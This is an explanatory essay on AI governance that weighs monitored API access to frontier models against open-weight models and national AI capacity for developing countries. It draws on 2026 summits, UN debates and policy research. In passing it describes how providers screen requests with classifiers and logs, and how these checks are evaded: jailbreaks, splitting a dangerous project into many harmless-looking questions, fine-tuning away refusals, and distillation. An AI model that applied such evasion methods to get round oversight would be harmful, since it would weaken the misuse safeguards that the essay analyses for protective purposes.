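# Monitored access to frontier AI as a compromise between global equity and misuse prevention

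## What monitored access is and what developing countries are asking for

Monitored access lets people use an AI model that stays on the provider's computers. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface, and the provider screens the requests, keeps records and can suspend anyone who breaks its rules. Commercial chatbots work roughly this way. In international politics, monitored access is also a proposed compromise between countries that want the most capable AI and the states and companies that have it.

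The dispute is over frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. Governments of developing countries want their hospitals, schools and firms to be able to use these models. The companies fear that a model able to help a vaccine laboratory could also help someone make a pathogen. Under monitored access, the proposed compromise, everyone could use a model but only its provider would have a copy.

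### Weights, APIs and open-weight models

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with the file and powerful enough hardware can use the model without permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, to add an ability that the developer deliberately left out or remove the refusals that the developer put in.

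An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the resulting choice for other countries as one between proprietary US systems and open-weight Chinese models. Users mostly reach the proprietary systems through an API (application programming interface), which sends requests to a model on the provider's computers and returns the answers without giving users the weights.

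The two differ most when something goes wrong. A provider can immediately revoke access to an API by closing one account, a country's accounts, or the whole service. To withdraw a downloaded file, a developer would have to find every copy, including those on machines it cannot reach and those that users may have passed on. The government with authority over an API provider can also revoke access, so a user abroad depends on both.

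### Shevlane's proposal

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gave the arrangement its name, which researchers still use. AI developers were then debating "publication norms", meaning which research results to release. Shevlane, at the University of Oxford, thought this framing was too narrow because a trained model is a tool as well as information. A developer can let people use the model without letting them copy or inspect the file. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The aim was to prevent dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible while preserving access to capabilities people can use safely.

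He divided the means into use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop the user from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. A developer who publishes the weights gives up the modification and reproduction controls, and so can no longer be sure that the use controls will last.

Shevlane gives DialoGPT as a failed attempt to get the benefits of both by publishing only part of a system. The Microsoft researchers who made this chatbot worried about its offensive answers, so they released the model without the final piece of code, which produces text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it, so leaving out the code never limited them to harmless uses. Engineers have also tried to lock models that run on the user's own machine, using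 expiring licence keys, encrypted weights that need a secret key, and networks built so that any change to the weights ruins their performance. Shevlane called this an "uphill struggle" and noted that the developer still cannot see what the user is doing.

API users can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights, by training a new model on its answers. This is called distillation. Shevlane suggested defending against it with a quota on how many requests each user may send.

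His main case was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and the harms he considered were mostly spam and mass-produced disinformation. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as pulling keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts. Governments now discuss far graver dangers, but the method has changed less.

Shevlane also addressed the complaint that this arrangement concentrates power in AI companies. He answered that companies need not make the decisions, since governments could set the terms of access, or an independent body could host many developers' models and apply common rules. He also distinguished between two things people call "democratising" AI, which are letting each person use a model as they like and giving people a collective say in how it is used. Publishing a model provides only the first,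 and may even undercut attempts to set common rules. This distinction makes most of what governments said about access in 2026 easier to follow.

### One request from Nairobi

Suppose a pharmacist in Nairobi wants to ask a frontier model whether two medicines interact badly. The steps below are a composite, and providers differ in how many they apply and how strictly. Shevlane has already described most of them in general terms.

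To open an account for ordinary use, the pharmacist may need only an email address and a payment card. For more sensitive uses, the provider may also check the pharmacist's identity by asking for a passport or proof of where they work. These checks are commonly called "know your customer", a term from banking. They matter most under tiered access, where the provider gives vetted users capabilities that it blocks for the public. A virologist at a recognised institute might then get answers that the pharmacist would not.

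The pharmacist's question travels to a data centre, possibly on another continent. Before the model processes the question, a smaller AI system called a safety classifier checks it for signs of danger and blocks it if it scores too high. The classifier should allow a question about drug interactions and block a request for the synthesis of a nerve agent. The provider sets the threshold for blocking. A strict threshold turns away some pharmacists and chemistry teachers, while a loose one lets more poisoners through.

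The model then produces its answer. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, which is another safeguard. A classifier also checks the answer before it reaches Nairobi, because a question that looks innocent can still draw out dangerous material. People who try to exploit this look for a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should have blocked. How often they succeed is a disputed empirical question.

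The pharmacist gets the answer within seconds, but the provider's monitoring can continue for weeks. The provider stores a record of the account, the question, the answer and the classifiers' scores. Automated tools later search these records for patterns that no single request reveals, such as a user splitting one dangerous project into forty harmless-looking questions. Staff review the cases the tools flag. If they find a breach, the provider can warn the user, limit the account or suspend it.

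Apart from the typing, all of this happens on machines the pharmacist doesn't own or see, under rules a foreign company wrote, and that company keeps the record of the question. If the pharmacist ran an open-weight model on a computer in Nairobi, none of the checks would have to happen, which is why one side of the debate favors open weights and the other considers them dangerous.

### What governments mean by access

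Three large diplomatic gatherings in 2026 put access to AI near the top of the agenda: the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, and the UN meetings in New York in September. Delegates used the word "access" for at least three demands: to use the models, to control them, and to have a say in the rules. Monitored access meets the demand for use fairly directly, but it meets much less of the demand for control. Whether it meets the demand for a say in the rules depends on who writes its terms.

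The New Delhi meeting was the fourth in a series that began in 2023 with a meeting on frontier risks at Bletchley Park in England. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, count fifteen references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration and none in New Delhi's. The New Delhi declaration focused instead on diffusion, which means getting AI into use in farming, health care, schools and government. In the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, the signatories recognised the importance of making AI resources affordable and accessible, so that all countries could "develop, adopt and deploy" the technology. The final list of endorsers includes 90 countries, among them the United States and China, as well as the European Union and the UN's agricultural development fund. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the demand simply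 when he spoke of AI services that "can reach everyone in society" (The Week, *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres pressed for access to AI for the billions of people who lack it, according to allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), in which three legal scholars review the delegations' statements, reports that the delegations split over human rights and said very little about where to handle risks to peace and security. Universal access, together with the ability to govern it, was the only recurring theme the scholars thought could yield real commitments.

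The data on which countries supply AI are better than the data on which countries use it. Third World Network, a developing-country advocacy group, cites an analysis by the think tank RAND of traffic to the major chatbot sites. In August 2025, American models drew about 93% of visits worldwide, Chinese models about 6%, and models from all other countries roughly 1%. A Kenyan who visits an American chatbot adds to the American share, so these figures measure dependence on suppliers, not how much each country uses AI. They are also more than a year old and exclude people who run downloaded models, so they probably understate the reach of Chinese open-weight systems.

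Equal access also does not guarantee equal service. A UN scientific panel's brief noted in November that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles (reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). The hoped-for economic gains are conditional too. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an IMF estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right conditions. It also cites the World Bank's much bolder claim that developing countries could fit a century of development into ten years if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, which an API account does not close.

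**Control.** The first verb in the New Delhi formula was "develop", and a country cannot develop much through someone else's API. The summit also produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for sharing the basic resources. Singh and colleagues connect it to the question of which countries produce AI and which consume it. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter, compared with 92 for the declaration. Governments seem to have found it easier to endorse the general aim than a framework for sharing, even a voluntary one. India is also pursuing its own computing capacity, with an announced target of 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI, by the end of 2026.

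Developing countries demanded control over AI most plainly in Geneva, where Uruguay's delegation spoke for the Group of 77 (2026), their main negotiating bloc at the UN, and for China. It argued that the next divide would be less about access to technology than about the "capacity to shape technology", meaning the ability to develop it, govern it and adapt it to national conditions. The group asked for technology transfer, financing, and support for universities and research centres. The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) of entrenched dependence on outside AI systems, including those that foreign developers had trained on these countries' own national data. The meeting's chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, listed as a point of emerging agreement that countries must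 build "capacity, not access alone", in the words of the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

These requests reflect a desire for technological sovereignty, a country's ability to decide for itself how a technology it depends on is run and used. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, endorsed a concrete version of it at a summit in Bridgetown in November. Asked by an interviewer whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, she agreed and said "It has to be a condition of the sale", allAfrica reported. A provider could grant this without giving up its models' weights. It could not so easily grant the power to keep a model running after the provider or its government has decided to stop, because the country would need its own copy of the model and the hardware to run it.

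**A say in the rules.** By September, AI had become central to UN diplomacy. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Guterres told the Assembly that the new power was "highly-concentrated" (Moyo, *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*, 2026).

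The sharpest objection came the next day, 23 September, at a Security Council meeting on frontier AI. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing countries could not accept a role as "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Dunya News reports that she also objected to these countries simply receiving standards they had little part in writing. Her objection is harder for monitored access to meet than a complaint about price or coverage, because a country whose citizens all had cheap, reliable accounts with a frontier provider would still be a mere user in her sense.

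Some evidence suggests that the exclusion she described is real. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. That is a majority, since CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. There was interest once the invitation came, as more than half of the written suggestions before the meeting were from Asia and Africa, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

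Giving developing countries a say in the rules is compatible with monitored access, at least in principle. A provider can keep the weights while an international body decides who gets access and on what grounds the provider may cut them off. Shevlane's proposal allowed for something similar. The obstacle is political. According to the Center on International Cooperation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the same Security Council meeting that talks between countries about AI must not slide into "global governance". The US government, for which he was speaking, has jurisdiction over most proprietary frontier models.

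### The proposed trade

The holders of the technology raised their own concerns at that meeting. France, which chaired it, argued that AI makes it easier to get cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, named biological weapons development as a leading misuse risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio listed catastrophic misuse as one of three major threats, alongside concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both Amodei's and Bengio's statements. Reducing one of Bengio's threats can worsen another, because keeping the weights in few hands guards against misuse but adds to the concentration of power.

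Concerns about misuse favour nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors hold a dangerous capability, while developing countries are asking for wider distribution. An equity bargain tries to reconcile the two by having countries without a technology accept limits on acquiring it in return for a share of its benefits. For AI, the holders of frontier models would promise other countries broad and dependable use of them. In return, these countries would accept that the provider keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can cut users off. In a stronger version, these countries would also agree not to build or spread comparable models themselves.

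In its Geneva statement, the Group of 77 endorsed safe and secure AI and human oversight, but it asked for technology and capacity without offering to give up anything in exchange. So far, such a trade has been proposed to developing countries more than by them.

Whether monitored access would be a good trade depends on several questions that evidence can help answer. Monitoring has to stop enough misuse to be worthwhile, or the holders of frontier AI gain little by offering access in this form. Open-weight models have to be far enough behind the frontier that anyone barred from the monitored service can't download a substitute. Countries receiving access need reason to believe it will continue during a crisis or a trade dispute, and they have to judge how much it would harm them to let a foreign company read what their ministries and hospitals ask. It is also unclear whether such a deal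 would last once both sides had what they wanted, with the United States and China already gathering partners into separate groups.

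## The case for monitored access as a compromise

Supporters of monitored access think the two sides mostly want different things: developing countries want to use frontier models, and the holders want to keep the weights. Researchers who study structured access and the sharing of AI's benefits have supplied the parts of this argument, which fit together as follows:

1. Most of the benefit of a frontier model comes from using it, which does not require the weights.
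2. Most users in developing countries could not afford to run a frontier model even if they had its weights.
3. To stop misuse, someone has to be able to see it and act on it.
4. An API lets people use a model widely while the provider watches for misuse and cuts off offenders.
5. Countries that get the use of a model without a copy of it get a fair share.

The first four claims are mainly empirical, but the fifth is a moral and political judgment that evidence for the other four cannot settle.

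The argument's main strength is that withholding the weights barely affects the pharmacist in Nairobi but denies someone who wants to strip out a model's refusals the one thing they need. Starting with an API also lets a provider later relax a rule that proves too strict or publish the weights. For the most dangerous models, the realistic alternative may be no foreign access at all, since a government that fears misuse is unlikely to permit downloads.

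### Using a model and adapting it

Some benefits of AI reach people who never use a model. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) gives the example of drug discovery, where patients can benefit from a medicine even if they could not operate the model that helped find it. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) write that most people "almost certainly will not need to develop their own systems from scratch".

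That is hard to dispute, but many uses fall between asking a chatbot questions and training a model from scratch. A health ministry might want to fine-tune a model on its own treatment guidelines, or on a language that the developer neglected. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) argues that adapting open models to national languages, legal systems, farming and health "delivers most of the developmental value at a fraction of the cost". If he is right, much of the benefit requires more access than a chat window provides. Neither he nor Dennis and colleagues measure how much of the value comes from each kind of use.

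Customers can adapt a model through an API if the provider lets them fine-tune it on the provider's machines. Researchers have described APIs with successive layers of access, from plain answers to fine-tuning and inspection of the model itself. But the provider decides which layers to offer. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises the concern that companies protecting their trade secrets may refuse deep access and so prevent uses with large social benefits.

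The claim about use therefore holds for the pharmacist, and for most people who want help with writing, coding or research in a major language. It is weaker for people whose language or field the developer has neglected, many of whom live in developing countries.

### Who could run a model and who could pay for one

Running a frontier model takes specialised chips, steady electricity and engineers to maintain it. The United Nations University argues in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that an AI system with an open-source licence can "still remain out of reach for most" because the data, computers and expertise are elsewhere. Civil society groups cited by Third World Network add that even open-source models often depend on proprietary systems for hosting and distribution. Sharing machines also spreads their cost. A pharmacist can use an expensive chip for a few seconds before someone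 in Lima uses it, whereas a clinic with its own chip would pay for it even while it sat idle overnight.

The cost argument supports central hosting, but it doesn't show that countries have to use a foreign developer's API. A national data centre could run an open-weight model for a whole country, or several countries could share a centre, as Stauffacher proposes.

Using someone else's model costs money too. Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Moderate use of a leading API (a million tokens, or word fragments, each of input and output) cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. These figures are almost two years old, and the price per token was already falling quickly. Even so, a promise of access may need to come with funding.

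Donors could subsidise access as they subsidise vaccines through Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. Governments could also lend poorer countries money to buy AI services from companies in the lending country. The US Export-Import Bank does this, but it authorised only about $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023. Dennis and colleagues doubted that companies would cut prices much for poorer countries, because some were reportedly losing money already and customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the discount. Cheaper accounts would not help the third of the world's population without reliable internet. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023.

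### Seeing misuse in time

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) apply the argument about misuse to specialised software that could help someone engineer a pathogen. They favour tiered access, partly because it makes illegitimate use less likely and partly because it provides "a foundation for oversight of how the tool is used". A developer who lets anyone download the tool gives up both advantages.

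Misuse can sometimes be stopped without monitoring the model. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order, and police can catch a plotter through an informant, whichever model the plotter used. But these defences come later, and someone planning a cyberattack may never order anything. Supporters of monitored access can safely claim that an API gives the provider an early chance to intervene, which publishing the weights would remove. The value of that chance depends on how well the safeguards work and on what else the same person can download.

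### Wide access is possible, but someone has to offer it

Ordinary chatbots already combine wide access with monitoring. In January 2025, OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states from ChatGPT, including China, Iran and Russia. Dennis and colleagues considered whether schemes for sharing AI might be redundant, since AI was spreading commercially without them.

The strongest models have been harder to get. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. It limited access to a few dozen enterprises in the United States, a restriction the API itself did not impose. A month later, *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026) said that the UK's AI Security Institute was the only body outside the US with access, and that the White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from admitting more users.

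*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes restricting access more tightly as models become more capable. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously. People doing research and development would register and prove their identity to use stronger models, and only vetted organisations with approved purposes could use frontier models. This is a reasonable way to limit misuse, but it would let a government truthfully promise AI for everyone while almost everyone in poor countries stayed in the bottom tier. A Kenyan research hospital's access to frontier models would depend on who did the vetting and what proof they accepted.

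So developing countries need someone to commit to offering access, as well as the technical means to provide it. The main proposals differ in who would commit and what they would want in return.

### Structured access among other ways of sharing AI

*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager et al., 2024), a white paper from GovAI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines ways to give the "Global AI Majority" more access to AI and more say over it, while also addressing the security and commercial concerns of the countries at the frontier. The paper uses the term for Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe.

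The paper considers options ranging from building domestic models to structured access to models that others have deployed, and assesses how feasible each is for these countries. A range of options is useful because the countries start from very different positions. India can attempt its own models, while a country short of chips, data and engineers may have no way to use a frontier model soon except through structured access. That option requires the least from the recipient country and also involves sharing the least technology with it.

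Adan and colleagues do not treat access to frontier models as enough. For the near term, they recommend expanding internet connections, building national data infrastructure, investing in AI education, and strengthening regional bodies so that these countries have more influence. They propose to resolve the wider conflicts over governance through "interest alignment, participatory architecture, and safety assurance". Monitored access fits best under safety assurance because it is a way to widen access while addressing security concerns.

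Dennis and colleagues compare three kinds of sharing, and their "access" category includes open-weight models as well as APIs.

| What would be shared | Examples | Main attraction | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Computing power, data, technical training | Countries can develop systems of their own | High cost; could help more people build dangerous systems |
| Access to finished models | Subsidised APIs, lower prices, open-weight models | Recipients avoid the cost of developing a model | Misuse, poor connectivity, dependence on the supplier |
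| Money | A share of company profits, tax revenue, a global fund | Recipients can spend it on whatever they need most | Resistance from companies and taxpayers; may do little for self-determination |

In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis call sharing access "relatively tractable" but say it needs careful governance to prevent malicious use. For frontier systems, the full report suggests structured access "at least initially", which leaves open whether developers should release the weights later.

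The kind of sharing that looks best depends on the motive. Dennis and colleagues identify three: economic development, technological self-determination and geopolitical advantage. A donor concerned with development might choose cheap access or cash. A government that wants to build its own industry would ask for computing power and training.

A frontier state might agree to share access for geopolitical reasons. It could make access conditional on joining safety agreements, or use it to win customers and allies. It could share defensive tools that stop cyberattacks before they cross borders. It might also persuade other countries that they don't need to race to build risky systems of their own. Dennis and colleagues note that sharing could have the opposite effect. In some models of AI competition, sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, which tempts the follower into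 a race it would otherwise have avoided. API access seems less likely to do this than giving away weights or chips, because it teaches the recipient less about how to build a rival system.

### Belfield's two routes

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes that the provider be a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. Belfield describes two ways the members could then use a model.

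Under central access, the partnership provides monitored access to users in every member country. Belfield argues for it on security grounds, because it reduces opportunities to steal the weights or misuse them.

With licensed transfer, the partnership sends the weights to an approved operator, which could be a company or a public agency, in each member country. The operator fine-tunes the model for particular uses and offers an API within its own borders. Responses may be faster, and the country gains a provider under its own laws. An international agency would monitor the operator to stop it from copying the model or fine-tuning it to add dangerous capabilities. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection.

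Licensed transfer would meet part of the demand for control, but every operator would hold model weights that criminals and foreign intelligence services might want to steal. RAND has defined five levels of security for weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third, which would probably stop cybercrime syndicates. To reach that level, a national operator in a poor country would need better security than the richest AI companies had then.

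Belfield designed both routes for the United States and allies such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He discusses developing countries in a footnote, where he gives moral reasons for sharing with them and says their bargaining power needs further research. Although the technical design could serve Kenya as well as Canada, the political design gives members no particular reason to include Kenya.

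### The India–US corridor

India has more bargaining power than most countries. Chaudhuri, a vice president of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, wrote his proposal while the Indian government was negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos. He expected US treaty allies to get access first, because many already have procedures for receiving controlled technology. India is not a treaty ally, and getting American jet engines and drones has taken it years of effort and pressure from the White House.

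He proposes a "Trusted AI Corridor", a standing set of rules between the two governments that would make it easier and clearly legal for American companies to give Indian users, firms and officials access to their most capable models. The governments and companies would negotiate the assurances India must give and the regulations it must change. He expects distillation by countries such as China and Russia to be a central American concern.

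For India, the case for monitored access rests on a lack of alternatives. In May 2026, Chaudhuri estimated that comparable Chinese models were seven to eighteen months behind. He thought using proprietary Chinese models for cybersecurity would be almost reckless, given the two countries' disputed border. Indian developers use open-weight Chinese models, and India's own models are improving. Until India's models are good enough, he sees "little choice" but to use American APIs.

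American companies would get secure access to a very large market. Microsoft and Google had invested more than $30 billion in India over the previous eight months, and the New Delhi summit produced $200 billion in investment commitments. Chaudhuri expects India to look for other suppliers and make its market harder to enter if it can't get the best models.

This makes the corridor more plausible than an appeal to generosity, because both governments would have something to lose if it failed. It also limits what the proposal can do for equity. Malawi cannot threaten to close a market that American companies have spent $30 billion to enter. If access spreads through deals like this one, countries will get it roughly in order of bargaining power, and the poorest will come last unless they negotiate as a group or someone acts on their behalf.

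### Use, control and a fair share

Monitored access meets countries' demand to use frontier AI well, provided someone pays for it and the service stays on. Its supporters claim much less for it as a way to give countries control over the AI they use. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to depend on a foreign model for its economy and public services, and that the supplier's government could exploit this dependence by threatening to cut off access. They suggest sharing computing power and training with countries that want self-determination.

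Other researchers who favour wider access also want more than an API. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) asked governments at the New Delhi summit to commit to open-weight models and shared public infrastructure. It also proposed easier licensing of proprietary models, similar to the patent pools that widened access to medicines. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines nonproliferation of dangerous capabilities with technology transfer and a redistribution of AI's economic gains. Stauffacher strongly supports a bargain, arguing that most countries will reject binding limits on extreme risks unless the same deal gives them access. But he means access to open models and shared computing centres, so a government could accept his whole argument and still turn down an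 API.

An API alone gives countries no say in the rules, so supporters of monitored access suggest additions that would. Dennis and colleagues propose "sharing governance" as another form of benefit sharing. They cite a UN finding that 118 countries were party to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while only the G7 members were party to all seven. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a more ambitious "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would give countries a legitimate channel to advanced AI and could offer membership as a reward for accepting common rules. Belfield expects power to be shared much less. In his partnership, the US government would probably make the decisions, and even its allies could only object or leave. *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*, published by Tech Policy Press, calls for arrangements that rely less on control by either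 the US or China.

Whether use alone is a fair share depends on why anyone owes developing countries a share. Belfield argues that everyone should benefit from so powerful a technology and that everyone bears some of its risks. The Oxford Martin initiative appeals to the internationally recognised right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. If the aim is better health, schooling and incomes, a cheap and dependable API could satisfy all three reasons. It might even serve poor countries better than open weights, because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, those countries have fewer resources to cope with a pandemic or cyberattack caused by someone else's misuse. But Wagner's complaint at the Security Council was about standing. People who share it think a country is owed some power over a technology that will shape its future, and they could accept every empirical claim in the argument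 for monitored access and still find it unfair.

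## The case for open weights and national capacity

People who share Wagner's objection to being "mere users" often want countries to have their own copies of models that they can alter and run domestically. In *Openness in AI development*, written for the digital rights organisation Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) calls openness "a path to long-term independence".

Four separate arguments support open weights and national capacity. First, if someone else can cut off a user's access, that user has only permission to use AI, which is less than having the capability. Second, serving local languages, laws and needs requires changing the model itself. Third, skills and income accumulate where people build and run models. Fourth, a country can "share" its AI while remaining in control. A government could accept any one of these arguments without the others, and open weights address some of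 them much better than others.

### Permission and capability

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call access to a foreign frontier model a privilege that the producing state can withdraw "in days, without notice, and without regard to alliances". They base this on an event in June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide.

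African users have particular reason to worry about who gets permission. According to a 2025 Brookings essay on AI safety research in Africa, developers alone decide what to share and with whom. Sienka Dounia, an African researcher interviewed for the essay, said his requests for access to models met with scepticism. The essay also cites a US rule of January 2025 that required licences to export the weights of models trained with the most computing power. The rule exempted 18 allies, none of them African. The US government has since dropped it.

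Open weights also protect against smaller interruptions. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, where one member complained that unannounced API updates had broken their workflows. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the version they tested. A health ministry that has spent months checking a model's advice on malaria may benefit from this more often than from protection against a diplomatic rupture.

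But open weights are of no use without computers to run them, as Reda Sadki of the Geneva Learning Foundation points out in *You cannot download a data centre* (2026). According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, running open models at scale requires either a domestic data centre, built on chips that major powers control, or a commercial cloud that is often based in one of those powers. A country that runs open models in its own data centre is still better placed than an API customer. A foreign government can refuse to sell it the next generation of chips, but would find it much harder to switch off the ones already installed, so the country's AI capacity would decline slowly instead of being cut off suddenly.

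Existing open-weight models could become outdated fairly quickly if developers stop publishing new ones. The share of notable new models with open weights fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025, and Meta, once a leading publisher of them, kept its recent Muse Spark model proprietary. Models already downloaded keep working, but the World Bank warns that they fall behind, which matters most for fraud detection and cyberdefence, where attackers keep getting better tools.

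Access to published weights cannot be revoked, which protects criminals as well as a health ministry. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. No one knows how to publish weights that only well-meaning people can keep, so anyone who makes the argument from permission is asking the holders of AI to give up the power to revoke anyone's access.

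### Languages, laws and local needs

The World Bank expects developing countries to gain most from adapting AI to local conditions, and says importing tools is not enough. Diagnostic models trained mainly on patients in rich countries are often less accurate for other populations, according to *From Divide to Delivery*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Farming systems trained on data from industrial agriculture frequently fail on smallholdings, where the soil and crops differ.

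Much of this doesn't require the weights, since a ministry can attach its own guidelines to every question it sends through an API. The case for having the weights is stronger when a model performs poorly in a language and needs extensive further training, when the provider refuses to allow that training, or when a clinic has no reliable internet connection.

The evidence on languages is mixed. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites reports that SEA-LION, a model developed by Singapore's government, outperforms leading corporate models on Indonesian languages, but some of the forum members in *Open AI in the Wild* found that proprietary models handled diverse languages better than open ones. Both can be true, because a determined public body can do better on the few languages it cares about than a large company that covers many tolerably. A country whose languages no company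 has covered well has the most to gain from trying to build its own model.

South Korea set out to build its own language models partly because it wanted answers that reflect what Koreans regard as historical truth, on which imported models equivocated. That is a reasonable goal for a democracy, but the same ability to build models would let a less democratic government decide what a model tells citizens about their own history, with no foreign provider able to object.

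Adaptation also conflicts with safety, because training a model in Hausa can also remove its refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls the equalising potential of open weights and their security risks "inseparable". This seems right for the strongest models, but many of the adaptations that developing countries want involve small models built for specific tasks. InkubaLM, a South African model for Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and other African languages, handles tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis and would be of little use to someone designing a pathogen. Governments could welcome open weights for models like this while still debating them for frontier models.

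### Where skills and income accumulate

Guinea has the world's largest reserves of bauxite, an ore that is processed to yield gallium for high-performance chips, but it makes almost no gallium itself. In 2022 it sent 81.5% of its bauxite to China, which produces about 99% of the world's gallium. Many people in developing countries fear a similar division of labour in AI, in which they supply data and customers while others do the valuable work.

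The World Bank describes how such a division can sustain itself. Skilled researchers attract companies and investors, whose money funds more research and new firms that attract more researchers. Companies with more users also collect more data, which helps them improve their models. Between 2011 and 2024, the United States gained a net total of about 197 leading AI authors and inventors a month, while India lost about 200. India still has the second most, after the United States, in these figures, which exclude China.

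Governments see domestic AI partly as a source of jobs. In *South-South AI Collaboration*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sharma and Munga (2026) find that national strategies across the Global South converge on economic development and economic security, which includes domestic ownership of what AI requires. In Africa, the most urgent reason for pursuing these goals is the need to create work for a large and growing young population.

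Open weights help with this only a little. Downloading a model doesn't give a country San Francisco's researchers or investors, and the forces that make a cluster of AI companies valuable also make it very hard to start one. Local firms can earn money by adapting and hosting open models, but API customers also build products and learn skills. India has more AI-related activity on GitHub, a platform where developers share code, than any rich country except the United States. This partly reflects India's population, and the data don't separate developers who use open models from those who use APIs.

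This third argument supports public spending on training, research and local companies better than it supports open weights themselves. A government that wants the hosting income also has to check who owns the data centre. James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, writes in CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* (2026) that a large foreign technology company can control a cloud service located in a developing country.

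### What the giver keeps

In their Tech Policy Press essay, Joanna Wiaterek and Jan Pieter Snoeij object to the vocabulary of benefit sharing. They argue that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and that talk of "benefits" can hide how much the profits depend on extraction from the countries now being offered a share. They give two precedents. Countries that supply genetic material for research usually don't receive the resulting products, such as those used in pandemics. And although the United Nations called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, most developing countries still get little economic use from space technology.

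A provider can keep control without threatening to cut anyone off. It sets the price, decides which features to offer, and gains influence as hospitals and ministries build their systems around its product. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare this to foreign aid, which donors also use to win influence, but they think recipients have fewer alternatives in AI because middle powers supply little of it.

Görgen makes a similar complaint about the New Delhi declaration, whose proposals are all voluntary. It contains no duty to transfer technology, no compulsory licensing of models and no regulation of market concentration. During the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact on AI and chip supply chains whose members get diplomatic help with buying advanced American semiconductors. President Lula was reluctant to endorse the declaration because it does not mention the United Nations. Brazil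 endorsed it anyway but stayed out of the pact. Görgen argues that the pact determines who gets access to the means of producing AI.

Companies now sell "sovereign AI" to meet the demand for independence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* cites a warning that such products can disguise a continuing dependence on the United States.

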